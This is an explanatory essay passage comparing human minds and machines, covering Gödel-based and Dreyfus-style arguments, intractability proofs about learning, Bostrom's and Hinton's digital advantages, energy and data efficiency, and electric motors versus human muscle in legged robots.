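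Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out what the argument assumes. The human must never accept a false statement of the relevant kind, or must at least be entitled to trust the particular system. There must also be one fixed machine to compare with the human, rather than a machine that keeps gaining new axioms. Defenders of machines answer that people make mistakes, and not only careless ones. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

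Lucas replied that we correct our contradictions when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including 0 = 1. Lucas describes mathematicians well, but a computer can also make guesses, notice contradictions and withdraw earlier statements. Turing had said in a 1947 lecture that theorems like Gödel's don't establish how intelligent a machine can be if it doesn't claim to be infallible.

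The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a neater reply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but that doesn't show that they are better at reasoning than Lucas.

Even if a version of the argument were sound, it would show only that each machine misses some truths that an ideal mathematician could see. Machines might still do mathematics better than we do, proving far more of the theorems that mathematicians care about, and proving them sooner. Penrose's conjecture is easier to challenge with evidence, because if mathematical insight depends on something no computer can do, we might expect computers to fail at problems that require a lot of insight. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026, including proofs of conjectures that mathematicians had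 failed to prove for decades, make such failures hard to believe in.

### Dreyfus on skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that much of what we know is skill that we can't write down as rules. A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how. A chess master sees at once which part of the board matters, without working through thousands of moves. More rules would not help, because we also have to know when a rule applies, and if that took a second rule, we would need a third to apply the second. Dreyfus thought that we escape this regress because we have bodies and needs and grow up among other people, so some things already matter to us. He concluded that a computer, which has only facts and rules, cannot acquire our skills.

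This was a good description of the programs Dreyfus was criticising. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957, compared its current position with a goal and chose from a list of operations, each meant to reduce a certain kind of difference between the two. Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved algebra problems written in English by matching the sentences to a small set of patterns and turning them into equations. Dreyfus doubted that successes on such well-defined problems would extend to everyday life, and he was largely right. Programmers who tried to write down common sense as rules kept running into exceptions.

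Learned systems avoid the problem because nobody has to state the rules. To train a neural network to recognise cats, engineers give it labelled photographs and use an automatic procedure that adjusts the strengths of its connections to reduce its mistakes. The computer still follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of the rules in the program describe a cat. Dreyfus himself distinguished behaviour that fits a law from behaviour that comes from following one. Planets, for example, stay in orbit without solving equations. Even if he is right that nobody can write our skills down, a machine can acquire a skill without a written description of it.

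In a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus accepted that neural networks don't need explicit rules, but doubted that they would generalise from examples as we do unless they shared our needs, desires and kind of body. Without these, a network might sort its examples by some feature that no person would care about. Some image classifiers have done this, learning to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them and then failing on cows at the beach.

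A machine that generalises differently from us will sometimes do worse, as with the cows, but it may also do better. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of positions, which Dreyfus said human masters do not do. AlphaGo Zero concentrates on the most promising moves, which is closer to his description of a master, but it learned to play without a body. Dreyfus gave good reasons to think that hand-written rules would not reproduce human skill, but these are not reasons to think that a machine must perform worse than a skilled human.

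### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith extend this pessimism to programs produced by machine learning. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they argue that engineers could build a machine with general intelligence only by modelling mathematically how the human mind works. They say the mind depends on the brain and the rest of the nervous system, which together form a complex system, and that no mathematical model can represent such a system well enough to reproduce what it does. A complex system in their sense keeps taking in energy, changes how it behaves and reacts differently in different contexts. Data from its past are therefore a poor guide to its future, and small errors in a model can grow into large ones.

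University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* compares artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and quotes Smith as saying that building one would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The comparison is poor because conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion in animals as well as in machines. Humans already have general intelligence, so no law of physics forbids it.

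Even if the brain is a complex system, a model may not have to reproduce it exactly. The weather is also a complex system. Computers can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months from now, but they forecast tomorrow's weather much better than a person looking at the sky. Engineers may not need a model of the mind at all. They designed the forklift without modelling a weightlifter's muscles, and AlphaGo Zero without modelling a Go player's brain. Evolution also produced human intelligence without a mathematical model.

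Smith told the University at Buffalo that machine learning can outperform humans in "completely rule-determined confined settings", but that it cannot discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment, which our brains do every day. According to the university, both authors also say that engineers cannot build a machine that rivals even a crow's cognitive performance.

Conversation is a fair test of this, because it has no complete set of rules and can turn to any subject. The first edition of the book, which argued that machines would not master human language, appeared a few months before ChatGPT. Language models now converse fluently about almost anything, although nobody has given them a mathematical model of a human speaker. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the models have not mastered language in the way that people do. That may be true, but it is a claim about copying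 people, and a machine could write a clearer letter than we can without copying us.

### A proof about learning to be human

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). Unlike Penrose, they accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program would behave as people do. They argue that finding such a program by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow too fast for anyone to succeed in practice.

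They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect as many error-free examples as necessary, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The aim is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that responds to situations as people might.

The standard for Ingenia's program is very low. Suppose that in each situation people might give any of 10 responses, out of 1,000 possible ones. A program that responded at random would be right 1% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat that by only a small margin, as long as the margin does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complicated. The learning method is also allowed to fail most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues still conclude that no fast method can meet this standard.

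Van Rooij and colleagues base their proof on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive a supply of questions with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either a short, fast program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We must decide which is true. They show that this problem is NP-hard, using a theorem from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as sudoku puzzles of any size, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

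Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it some of the questions with their answers, and test the resulting program on new questions. If the program beat coin-tossing, we would know that a perfect program existed. If several attempts all failed, we could be fairly sure that none did. The method would therefore give us a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so if that problem has no fast solution, no such learning method exists.

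*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out a gap in this proof. Ingenia needs a method that can learn from human behaviour, but the questions in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every source of examples, but people are only one source. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, people playing chess make legal moves, which excludes most ways of moving pieces around a board.

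To show the problem, Guerzhoy replaces situations with photographs. The same proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Some sources of examples are unlearnable in practice. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner could find no pattern to use. Someone might argue that human behaviour includes examples like this, because people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including a hash function. Guerzhoy replies that people write down intermediate steps, and that learning may become much easier if the examples include them. The problem might be hard if the steps were left out, but it would also be artificial.

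Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia's ideal conditions make the task easier than the one that real engineers face, so the real task must be at least as hard as Ingenia's. Guerzhoy points out that they also made Ingenia's task harder in one way, by requiring success on sources that have nothing to do with people. This objection defeats the proof as it stands, but it does not show that a machine can learn to behave as we do, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does.

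Guerzhoy adds a broader objection in the 2026 paper. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that speak. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either apparently intractable problems have fast solutions or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against the sweeping claim by van Rooij and colleagues that the creation of minds cannot be automated. It has less force against their theorem, because evolution did not rely on samples of human behaviour.

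A repaired proof would still be about imitating people, because Ingenia's program succeeds when it does something a person might do. A chess program that found brilliant moves no person would consider would fail this test. AlphaGo Zero did not learn from human games, so a limit on learning from human behaviour would not have applied to it.

Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to separate capacities such as language and reasoning. They argue that modeling each capacity and then combining the models would give engineers a fast way to model the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. But this would show only that engineers must fail at some step. They might model every capacity separately and fail only at combining the models. A machine also does not need a whole mind to beat us at one task.

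### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had assumed in hundreds of papers to show that problems are hard. The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of conditions with at most three parts, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find out whether the letters can be made true or false in a way that satisfies every condition. With n letters there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Good methods avoid trying them all, but under the hypothesis even the best method needs exponential time on the hardest puzzles, so each extra letter multiplies the work by roughly a fixed factor.

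Models from OpenAI and Anthropic each found a method faster than this. Lean, a program that checks a proof step by step, verified OpenAI's proof the day after the model found it, and Anthropic published Lean files with its own proof. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm also counts all the solutions, which is generally harder than finding out whether any exist. Neither algorithm is meant for practical use.

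The theorem about Ingenia does not depend on this hypothesis. It relies on NP-hardness and the assumption that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, solves every problem in NP. This assumption is weaker than the hypothesis that failed, and most computer scientists believe it, though nobody has proved it. A problem counts as tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Many growth rates, such as 2 to the power √n, are faster than any fixed power of n but slower than exponential. When n is 10,000, n² is 100 million steps, which a laptop can handle in a moment, while 2 to the power √n is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years. The exponential 2ⁿ has more than 3,000 digits.

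However, NP-hardness alone does not establish how quickly the work grows. Van Rooij and colleagues write that any attempt to scale up to human-level complexity will consume an "astronomical" amount of resources, and that AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations. These claims require a further assumption about rates of growth, and the best-known such assumption has turned out to be false. NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases. The MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams points out, in an interview in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, that people solve SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, all the time in practice.

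Such limits would also apply to us. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, a brain cannot get around a problem that is hard for every computer. People also had no evident advantage in finding out where the limits are. Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years and had repeatedly tried and failed to refute a stronger version of it. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the original with Ramamohan Paturi, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he would have much preferred a disproof from a human who could explain the thinking behind it.

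## The view that a different mechanism gives machines an advantage

Brains and computers share some mathematical limits, but brains also have to fit inside a skull, run on food and grow from a single cell. Some people therefore reverse the argument from mechanism and say that machines can surpass us partly because they work differently, just as a forklift can lift more than we can because it doesn't rely on muscle.

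This reverse argument is also missing a premise. A machine's parts may be far faster or more durable than ours, but that helps only if the task depends on speed or durability and nothing else in the machine cancels the gain.

### Bostrom's ten advantages

The best-known list of such advantages is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Five of its ten advantages come from hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a 2-gigahertz processor ticks two billion times a second, ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange signals using light, which travels at 300 million metres a second.

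Slow signals also limit how large a brain can be. If any two parts must exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, each signal has 5 milliseconds to arrive, and at 120 metres a second it covers only 60 centimetres. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet by the same standard. Computers can also have more parts than a brain and a larger working memory than humans, who can hold only four or five items at once. Brains also tire after a few hours of work.

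The other five advantages come from software. Engineers can easily edit a program to see what happens, and copy it as often as they like. The copies can share a goal and swap memories. Lastly, a machine could have specialised equipment for tasks that we do with general-purpose thinking. Seeing feels effortless to us because much of the brain is dedicated to it, and Bostrom suggests that a machine might have something similar for engineering or business strategy.

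The figure of ten million depends on which firing rate is used for neurons. ZME Science reports that they can fire up to 500 times a second but average about four, because every signal uses energy. The processor's clock is 4 million times faster than the maximum rate and 500 million times faster than the average. A clock tick and a neuron's firing also involve different amounts of work, since a neuron may combine signals from thousands of other cells when it fires. Bostrom himself wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers.

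The difference in speed matters most when steps have to follow one another. Bostrom estimates that the brain cannot perform much more than a hundred successive steps a second. It compensates by doing many things at once, which works well for recognising a face but not for long division, where each step needs the result of the one before.

### A faster part in a slow world

Bostrom also imagines an exact software copy of a human brain running 10,000 times faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage, in which this mind reads a book in a few seconds and watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A fall of one metre would in fact seem to take about an hour and a quarter. At a million times normal speed, the mind would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

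Even a very fast mind has to wait for a falling cup to land if it needs to know whether the cup breaks. Suppose a chemist takes 100 hours to solve a problem, spending 90 of them thinking and 10 waiting for reactions to finish. If the chemist thinks a million times faster, the 90 hours shrink to about a third of a second, but the reactions still take 10 hours, so the whole job is only about ten times faster.

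In general, if a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With *p* = 0.9, the overall speedup cannot exceed 10, however large *s* is. For the chemist's whole job to become a million times faster, the reactions would have to finish in about 0.04 seconds.

The amount of computation a task requires can also offset the gain in speed. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a chatbot's reply takes roughly 100 trillion calculations. The chips do many of these at once, but the model still has to produce its words in order. It might write fifty words a second, perhaps twenty times as fast as people talk, even though the chips' clocks run ten million times faster than neurons fire. Running a copy of a whole brain could take far more computation.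 Kaj Sotala cites estimates of between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ would run the copy at normal speed if the lowest estimate is right, but ten million times too slowly if the highest is.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, considers copying a more important advantage than speed. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections. On digital computers, anyone who has the weights can run exactly the same network on another machine. Hinton contrasts this with "mortal computation", a term he introduced in 2022. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) explains that a low-power analog computer could learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware, but its knowledge would then be lost when that hardware failed. Brains have the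 same limitation, because your connection strengths suit your own neurons and would be useless in anyone else's head.

Digital copies can also learn together. Suppose three copies of a network start with the same weights, and each trains on a different document. One connection has a weight of 0.50. To reduce its errors, the first copy would raise this weight by 0.06, the second would raise it by 0.04, and the third would lower it by 0.01. The average change is +0.03, so all three set the weight to 0.53. They do the same for every other weight and then move on to new documents. If the documents are equally long, the result is the same as if a single network had trained on all three at once, so each copy gains from two documents it never processed.

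Digital copies of a network can share what they learn by averaging their weights, because each weight does the same job in every copy. Nobody could average two brains, since no connection in one corresponds to a particular connection in the other. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the student has to rebuild it. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton AI and our future*, a set of notes on one of Hinton's lectures, estimates that a sentence conveys about 100 bits, while two digital agents share a billion bits when they average their weights. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton concluded in a 2025 lecture that digital networks are millions of times more efficient than we are at sharing information, and that this is one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

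Counting bits probably exaggerates the difference. "The bridge is out" is a short message, but it can change a driver's whole route because the driver already knows about bridges and rivers. Many of the billion bits, by contrast, are adjustments too small to noticeably change what the network does. Identical copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a patient who consults three copies of one model is less likely to get a useful disagreement than one who consults three doctors. Still, pooling lets a network learn in months from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

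### Twenty watts

To run copies of the same weights on any machine, digital computers need precisely made parts that behave identically, and Hinton acknowledges that this takes a lot of energy. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes the same trade-off, suggesting that engineers might save a great deal of power if they gave up the ability to copy a program onto millions of devices.

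The human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November 2026 could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, enough to power about 52 million brains. This is not a fair comparison, because a data centre can work for millions of people at once.

A fairer comparison is the energy used for one task. Google's paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in a little under two minutes. So if you would need ten minutes to write an equally good answer, the chatbot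 uses less energy than your brain would. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use substantially more per request.

The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, seems to contradict this when it reports that a live conversation with a model such as ChatGPT takes at least 100 times the power of a human brain. But power is the rate of energy use, and the chips need only seconds for a reply and can serve many users at once. The magazine adds that its comparison understates the difference, since only a small part of the brain is used for the conversation. One could reply that a brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts at rest.

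Brains have a much clearer advantage in the energy they use to learn. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so the same energy would power nearly 90,000 brains to age twenty. But each person has to learn to read separately, while a company can train a model once and let everyone use it. Machine learning may therefore take less energy overall if a hundred million people need a skill, though not if only a few do.

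Still, the brain is not as efficient as a computing system could be. At least half of its energy goes on keeping neurons charged and ready to fire, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) reports that a neuron uses about 100 million times more energy for each bit it computes than the minimum set by the simplest physical theory. A machine therefore has plenty of room to do better, though today's computers also fall far short of that limit.

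### What a child hears

A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Companies train large language models on trillions of words, a significant share of all the text on the internet. Even one trillion words is nearly 14,000 times as many as the child has heard.

The child and the model don't learn the same things. The child also sees, touches and asks questions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped for learning. The model learns tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, which no ten-year-old knows. Hinton, in remarks reported by MIT Sloan, points out that AI models know about a thousand times as much as a person while having far fewer connections. Perhaps brains use a great many connections to get the most out of a little experience, while models use a great deal of experience to get the most out of relatively few connections.

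Needing so much data matters little where data are plentiful or a machine can make its own, as AlphaGo Zero did, but it is a serious handicap for a machine doing a doctor's work on a new disease with forty known patients. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026) describes an 11-person company that aims to train models on far less data, partly for businesses that have little of their own. One of its founders, Aidan Smith, suspects that such models might have to be larger than today's and no cheaper to run, and cites the brain as a precedent.

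### The Bitter Lesson

If machines have different strengths from ours, programmers who make them imitate human thinking may be wasting those strengths. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that AI researchers did this for most of 70 years. They built in their own knowledge of a subject, which helped at first but then stopped helping. Computing kept getting cheaper, and general methods that could use more of it overtook this approach. Sutton singles out two such methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

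In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost to the deep search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some disappointed researchers objected that people don't play chess this way. They were right, but the difference didn't stop the program from winning. Human-knowledge approaches to Go lost in a similar way about twenty years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. They lost to statistical methods that used less knowledge of speech and more computation.

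General methods are seldom as free of human knowledge as the lesson suggests. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small detector to every part of an image. This builds in something people already knew, that a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. Language models take in even more human knowledge through text that people wrote. Sutton's examples also come from fields where researchers had either a clear way to score success or many recordings and pictures to learn from. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale keeps winning but asks for what range of problems this is true.

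It is also debatable how much the winning methods differ from our own. Searching through millions of chess positions is quite unlike human play, but people also learn from experience, and Sutton wants machines that "can discover like we can". The essay is good evidence against copying our conclusions into machines by hand, but weaker evidence that machines win by being unlike us.

### What birds tell us about brains

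Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 parody about birds and flying machines, draws from it a broader reply to people who think AI will be hard to build because the brain is so complex, or because it needs so little energy and data. He argues that the brain would look just as complex and efficient even if a simple network ten times its size could do everything it does.

Evolution could not have used the simple design, which needs a much larger brain and much more experience. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, and the baby's head would still have to fit through the birth canal. Ten times as much experience would also be hard to provide, because a childhood ten times longer leaves far more time to be killed by predators. Brains instead had to evolve clever ways to make do with less, over millions of generations. Engineers don't need these savings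 because they can plug a machine into the mains. Aeroplanes similarly fly without a bird's energy efficiency or its ability to take off from a branch.

Kokotajlo thinks early flying machines mainly lacked a strong, light engine. His data show that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. More power would not have made a bad design such as Leonardo da Vinci's fly, but it made a good design easier to find. The corresponding milestone for AI would be a network as large as a brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. A speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* roughly estimates that a brain performs 10²⁷ operations in a lifetime, and Ostrovsky gives about 10²⁶ for training a recent leading model. If these figures are even roughly right, AI developers are approaching the milestone now.

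Kokotajlo also says that a better argument against him would have to show that powerful AI requires the missing property and that engineers won't soon find a way to supply it. In his example about data, an AI that learned slowly might never be fit to run a company, because by the time it had enough experience, the world would have changed or it would have made too many expensive mistakes. He calls this a good argument but suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's efficiency. Results in mathematics have since supported his view, as AI systems proved long-standing conjectures in 2026 without first matching a child's ability to learn from little data.

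However, it is hard to generalise from one successful case, and Kokotajlo himself calls the aeroplane weak evidence. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds and used what they learned to develop simple models of lift. Kokotajlo answers that such insights determined who invented the aeroplane, not the decade in which it was invented, but a single invention can't show whether better engines would have been enough without those insights.

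Other attempts to replace a biological mechanism have been less successful. A dialysis machine is far bulkier than a kidney and uses much more power, yet it cleans the blood less well. Kokotajlo says he would like to see a proper study of how often engineers succeed at building something that nature already has. Until someone does one, we don't know whether engineers can surpass the brain, as they did the wing, or will fall short, as they have with the kidney.

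## Motors and muscles compared

Muscle is a simpler test case than the brain or the kidney because engineers can measure a muscle and its replacement on the same scales. Most running robots use electric motors, which can be more powerful than muscles for their weight, yet until recently these robots ran worse than humans.

### Sliding filaments and spinning rotors

A muscle fibre is a chain of short units called sarcomeres. Each contains thick filaments of the protein myosin and thin filaments of the protein actin, which overlap like loosely interlaced fingers. Tiny heads on the myosin filaments grip the actin filaments, pull them a few millionths of a millimetre, let go and grip again further along. The filaments slide past each other without changing length, so the sarcomere shortens. Each time a head grips and lets go, it uses one molecule of ATP. The tiny movements of thousands of sarcomeres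 in a row add up to one we can see.

A muscle pulls hardest when it barely moves, because many heads can then hold on at once. As the filaments slide faster, each head has less time to take hold, and the pull weakens. Power is force times speed, so a muscle delivers none when it strains against a wall or shortens too fast to pull. Its power peaks in between, at about a third of its greatest force, according to *Matching Mechanics and Energetics of Muscle Contraction Suggests Unconventional Chemomechanical Coupling*. The speed at that point is about a third of the muscle's top speed, according to the supplement to *Why animals can outrun robots*, a review of running animals and machines by Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024). Peak power is therefore about a ninth of what the muscle would deliver if it could combine full force with full speed. A muscle also wastes more energy when it shortens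 quickly, as Wallace Fenn first observed in frog muscle in 1923, according to *Effects of cross-bridge compliance on the force-velocity relationship and muscle power output*.

An electric motor relies on the force between a magnetic field and a wire that carries a current. In a common design, coils of wire surround a rotor, an axle with magnets fixed to it. The coils push the magnets round, and electronics switch the current from coil to coil so that the rotor keeps turning. Torque, the strength of the turning, equals the force times its distance from the axle and is measured in newton-metres.

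A motor's torque is proportional to its current, but the heat produced in the wire is proportional to the current squared, so doubling the torque quadruples the heating. Raising the speed adds much less heat. With enough voltage, a motor can keep its torque as it spins faster, which a muscle cannot do. Since power is torque times speed, the easiest way to get more power from a motor of a given weight is to run it fast.

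A motor can also drive a joint both ways, because reversing the current reverses the rotor. A muscle can only pull, so a second muscle has to pull the joint back, and each contributes power for only part of a stride.

### What gears cost

Knees and hips turn far more slowly than most motors. Suppose a motor produces 1 newton-metre at 5,000 revolutions a minute, and a robot's knee needs 50 newton-metres at 100 revolutions a minute. A gearbox with a ratio of 50 to 1 multiplies the torque by 50 and divides the speed by 50. If the gears lost no energy, the power would stay the same, at about 520 watts.

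Real gears lose some of that power to friction, and they make the joint harder for an outside force to move. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) points out that the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio. When an outside force bends the knee in the example, the rotor has to speed up 50 times as much as the knee. The gears also multiply the torque this takes by 50 at the knee, so the rotor's inertia feels 2,500 times as large. With a ratio of 10 to 1, it would feel only 100 times as large. This matters when a foot hits the ground, because a leg that cannot give way passes the shock to its gears.

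Gears also add weight, which lowers a motor's power per kilogram. Colmenares, Kania and colleagues (2020), in *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator*, measured this effect for a one-gram motor in a small flapping robot. The bare motor produced 263 watts per kilogram. That fell to 127 with a plastic gearbox and to 76 with a metal one, which wasted less energy but weighed more than the motor itself.

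*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) explains how these drawbacks shaped the history of legged robots. Manufacturers had long built motors for high speed, so early robots needed large gear ratios, and their stiff joints coped badly with impacts. Some engineers put a spring between the gears and the leg, which softened the shocks but made the leg harder to control quickly and precisely. Others used hydraulic cylinders, which are driven by oil, like the forklift's. Hydraulic robots such as Boston Dynamics' BigDog moved impressively, but their hydraulic systems were complicated, expensive, inefficient and noisy, and they leaked.

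The solution that caught on was to make the motor wide and flat, so that the magnetic force acts further from the axle and produces more torque. Such a motor needs only a low gear ratio, so the joint gives way when the ground pushes back. Because there is so little friction in the gears, the current is also a fairly accurate measure of how hard the joint is pushing, and the robot can control its force without a separate force sensor. Frey and colleagues describe a boom in four-legged and humanoid robots built this way, which engineers helped by publishing their designs.

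Motors now compare well with human muscles in torque per kilogram. *X2-N* (2026) describes a humanoid whose largest actuator (the part that moves a joint) weighs 990 grams and reaches 120 newton-metres, or about 121 per kilogram, with a gear ratio of 16 to 1. Burden and colleagues' supplement gives 133 newton-metres per kilogram for the muscles that bend the human elbow and 120 for those that extend the ankle. It gives only 6 to 10 for three large muscles in a greyhound's hind leg, which seem to be specialised for speed. Muscles vary so much that knowing something is powered by muscle doesn't tell us how strong it is.

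A motor may hold its peak torque only briefly, which the peak figure alone does not show. *AthenaZero* (2026) describes a two-armed robot with gear ratios of 10 to 1 or less. Its designers aimed for about 90 newton-metres at the shoulder, to match a human. They ignored heat when they chose the motors because they wanted the robot to move fast in short bursts.

### Twenty-seven robots and a reference man

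Riener, Rabezzana and Zimmermann (2023), in *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?*, compared robots with people part by part and activity by activity. They chose 27 legged robots that could in principle work where people live. The robots had to be slim enough to fit through a doorway, at least half a metre tall and quiet enough for indoor use, which excluded BigDog. The human standard was a "reference man" aged 20 to 30, 170 centimetres tall and weighing 70 kilograms.

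A large robot may lift more than a small one simply because it is large. To make the comparison fair, Riener and colleagues divided each result by mass, size, power consumption or a similar quantity. People naturally walk at about 1.4 metres a second, or 0.020 metres a second per kilogram for the reference man. Cassie, a 31-kilogram robot that consists of little more than a pair of legs, reaches 2.1 metres a second, or 0.068 per kilogram.

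Dividing by mass can also be unfair. A 20-kilogram child walking at 1 metre a second scores 0.050 and easily beats the adult, because walking speed doesn't rise in proportion to weight. Riener and colleagues accept that the method is reliable only for robots close to human size. They also note that Cassie benefits from having no trunk, arms or head. Its successor Digit, which has a trunk and arms, is heavier and walks at no more than 1.5 metres a second.

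Power per kilogram makes more sense for actuators, since two identical motors together weigh twice as much as one and deliver twice the power. Riener and colleagues collected these figures from earlier studies:

| Actuator | Power per kilogram | Efficiency | Force per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human muscle | 50 W sustained, 100–400 W at peak | about 40% | 0.1 N sustained, 0.35 N at peak |
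| Electric motor | 312 W, about double with active cooling | up to 96% | depends on the gears |
| Hydraulic cylinder | 817 W | 53% | 20–30 N |
| Pneumatic artificial muscle (shortens when air fills it) | 350 W | 49% | 0.7–1.2 N |
| Shape-memory alloy (changes shape when heated) | 50,000 W | 1–10% | 200 N |

The motor delivers about six times as much power per kilogram as muscle can sustain, though muscle's peak power can exceed that of the uncooled motor. Shape-memory alloys appear to offer the most power, but they waste nearly all their energy, and nobody had shown them working in a human-sized robot with many joints.

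The figures for machines leave out batteries, pumps, gears and cooling, while muscle contains some of its own power supply. This makes the machines look better than they are, but probably not by enough to reverse the result for sustained power. The missing parts would have to weigh more than five times as much as the motor to bring its 312 watts per kilogram down to muscle's 50. Muscle's figure also leaves out the organs it needs, such as the heart, lungs and gut.

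Adding gears and springs narrows the gap between motors and muscles in power per kilogram. Burden and colleagues' supplement gives 1,000 to 10,000 watts per kilogram for typical bare motors, far more than Riener and colleagues do, partly because a motor's maximum power depends on how long it has to run without overheating. For three complete actuators with springs and either gears or screws, the supplement gives only 94, 329 and 426 watts per kilogram. The muscles that straighten the human knee produce 117 over five to ten minutes of cycling, more than the weakest of the three actuators.

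Motors overheat, although they don't tire as muscles do. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot called BP2 that ran on a treadmill at more than 10 metres a second for 86 seconds, much longer than any sprinter could keep up that speed. The hardest-working hip joint warmed by about 1.8°C every second, or some 155°C in all. As a motor gets hotter it loses torque, until the robot can no longer push hard enough to stay balanced. Muscle also had an advantage at the start of a sprint. Over the first five metres, BP2 accelerated at 2.38 metres per second squared, compared with 2.8 for untrained adults and 4.8 for a trained sprinter.

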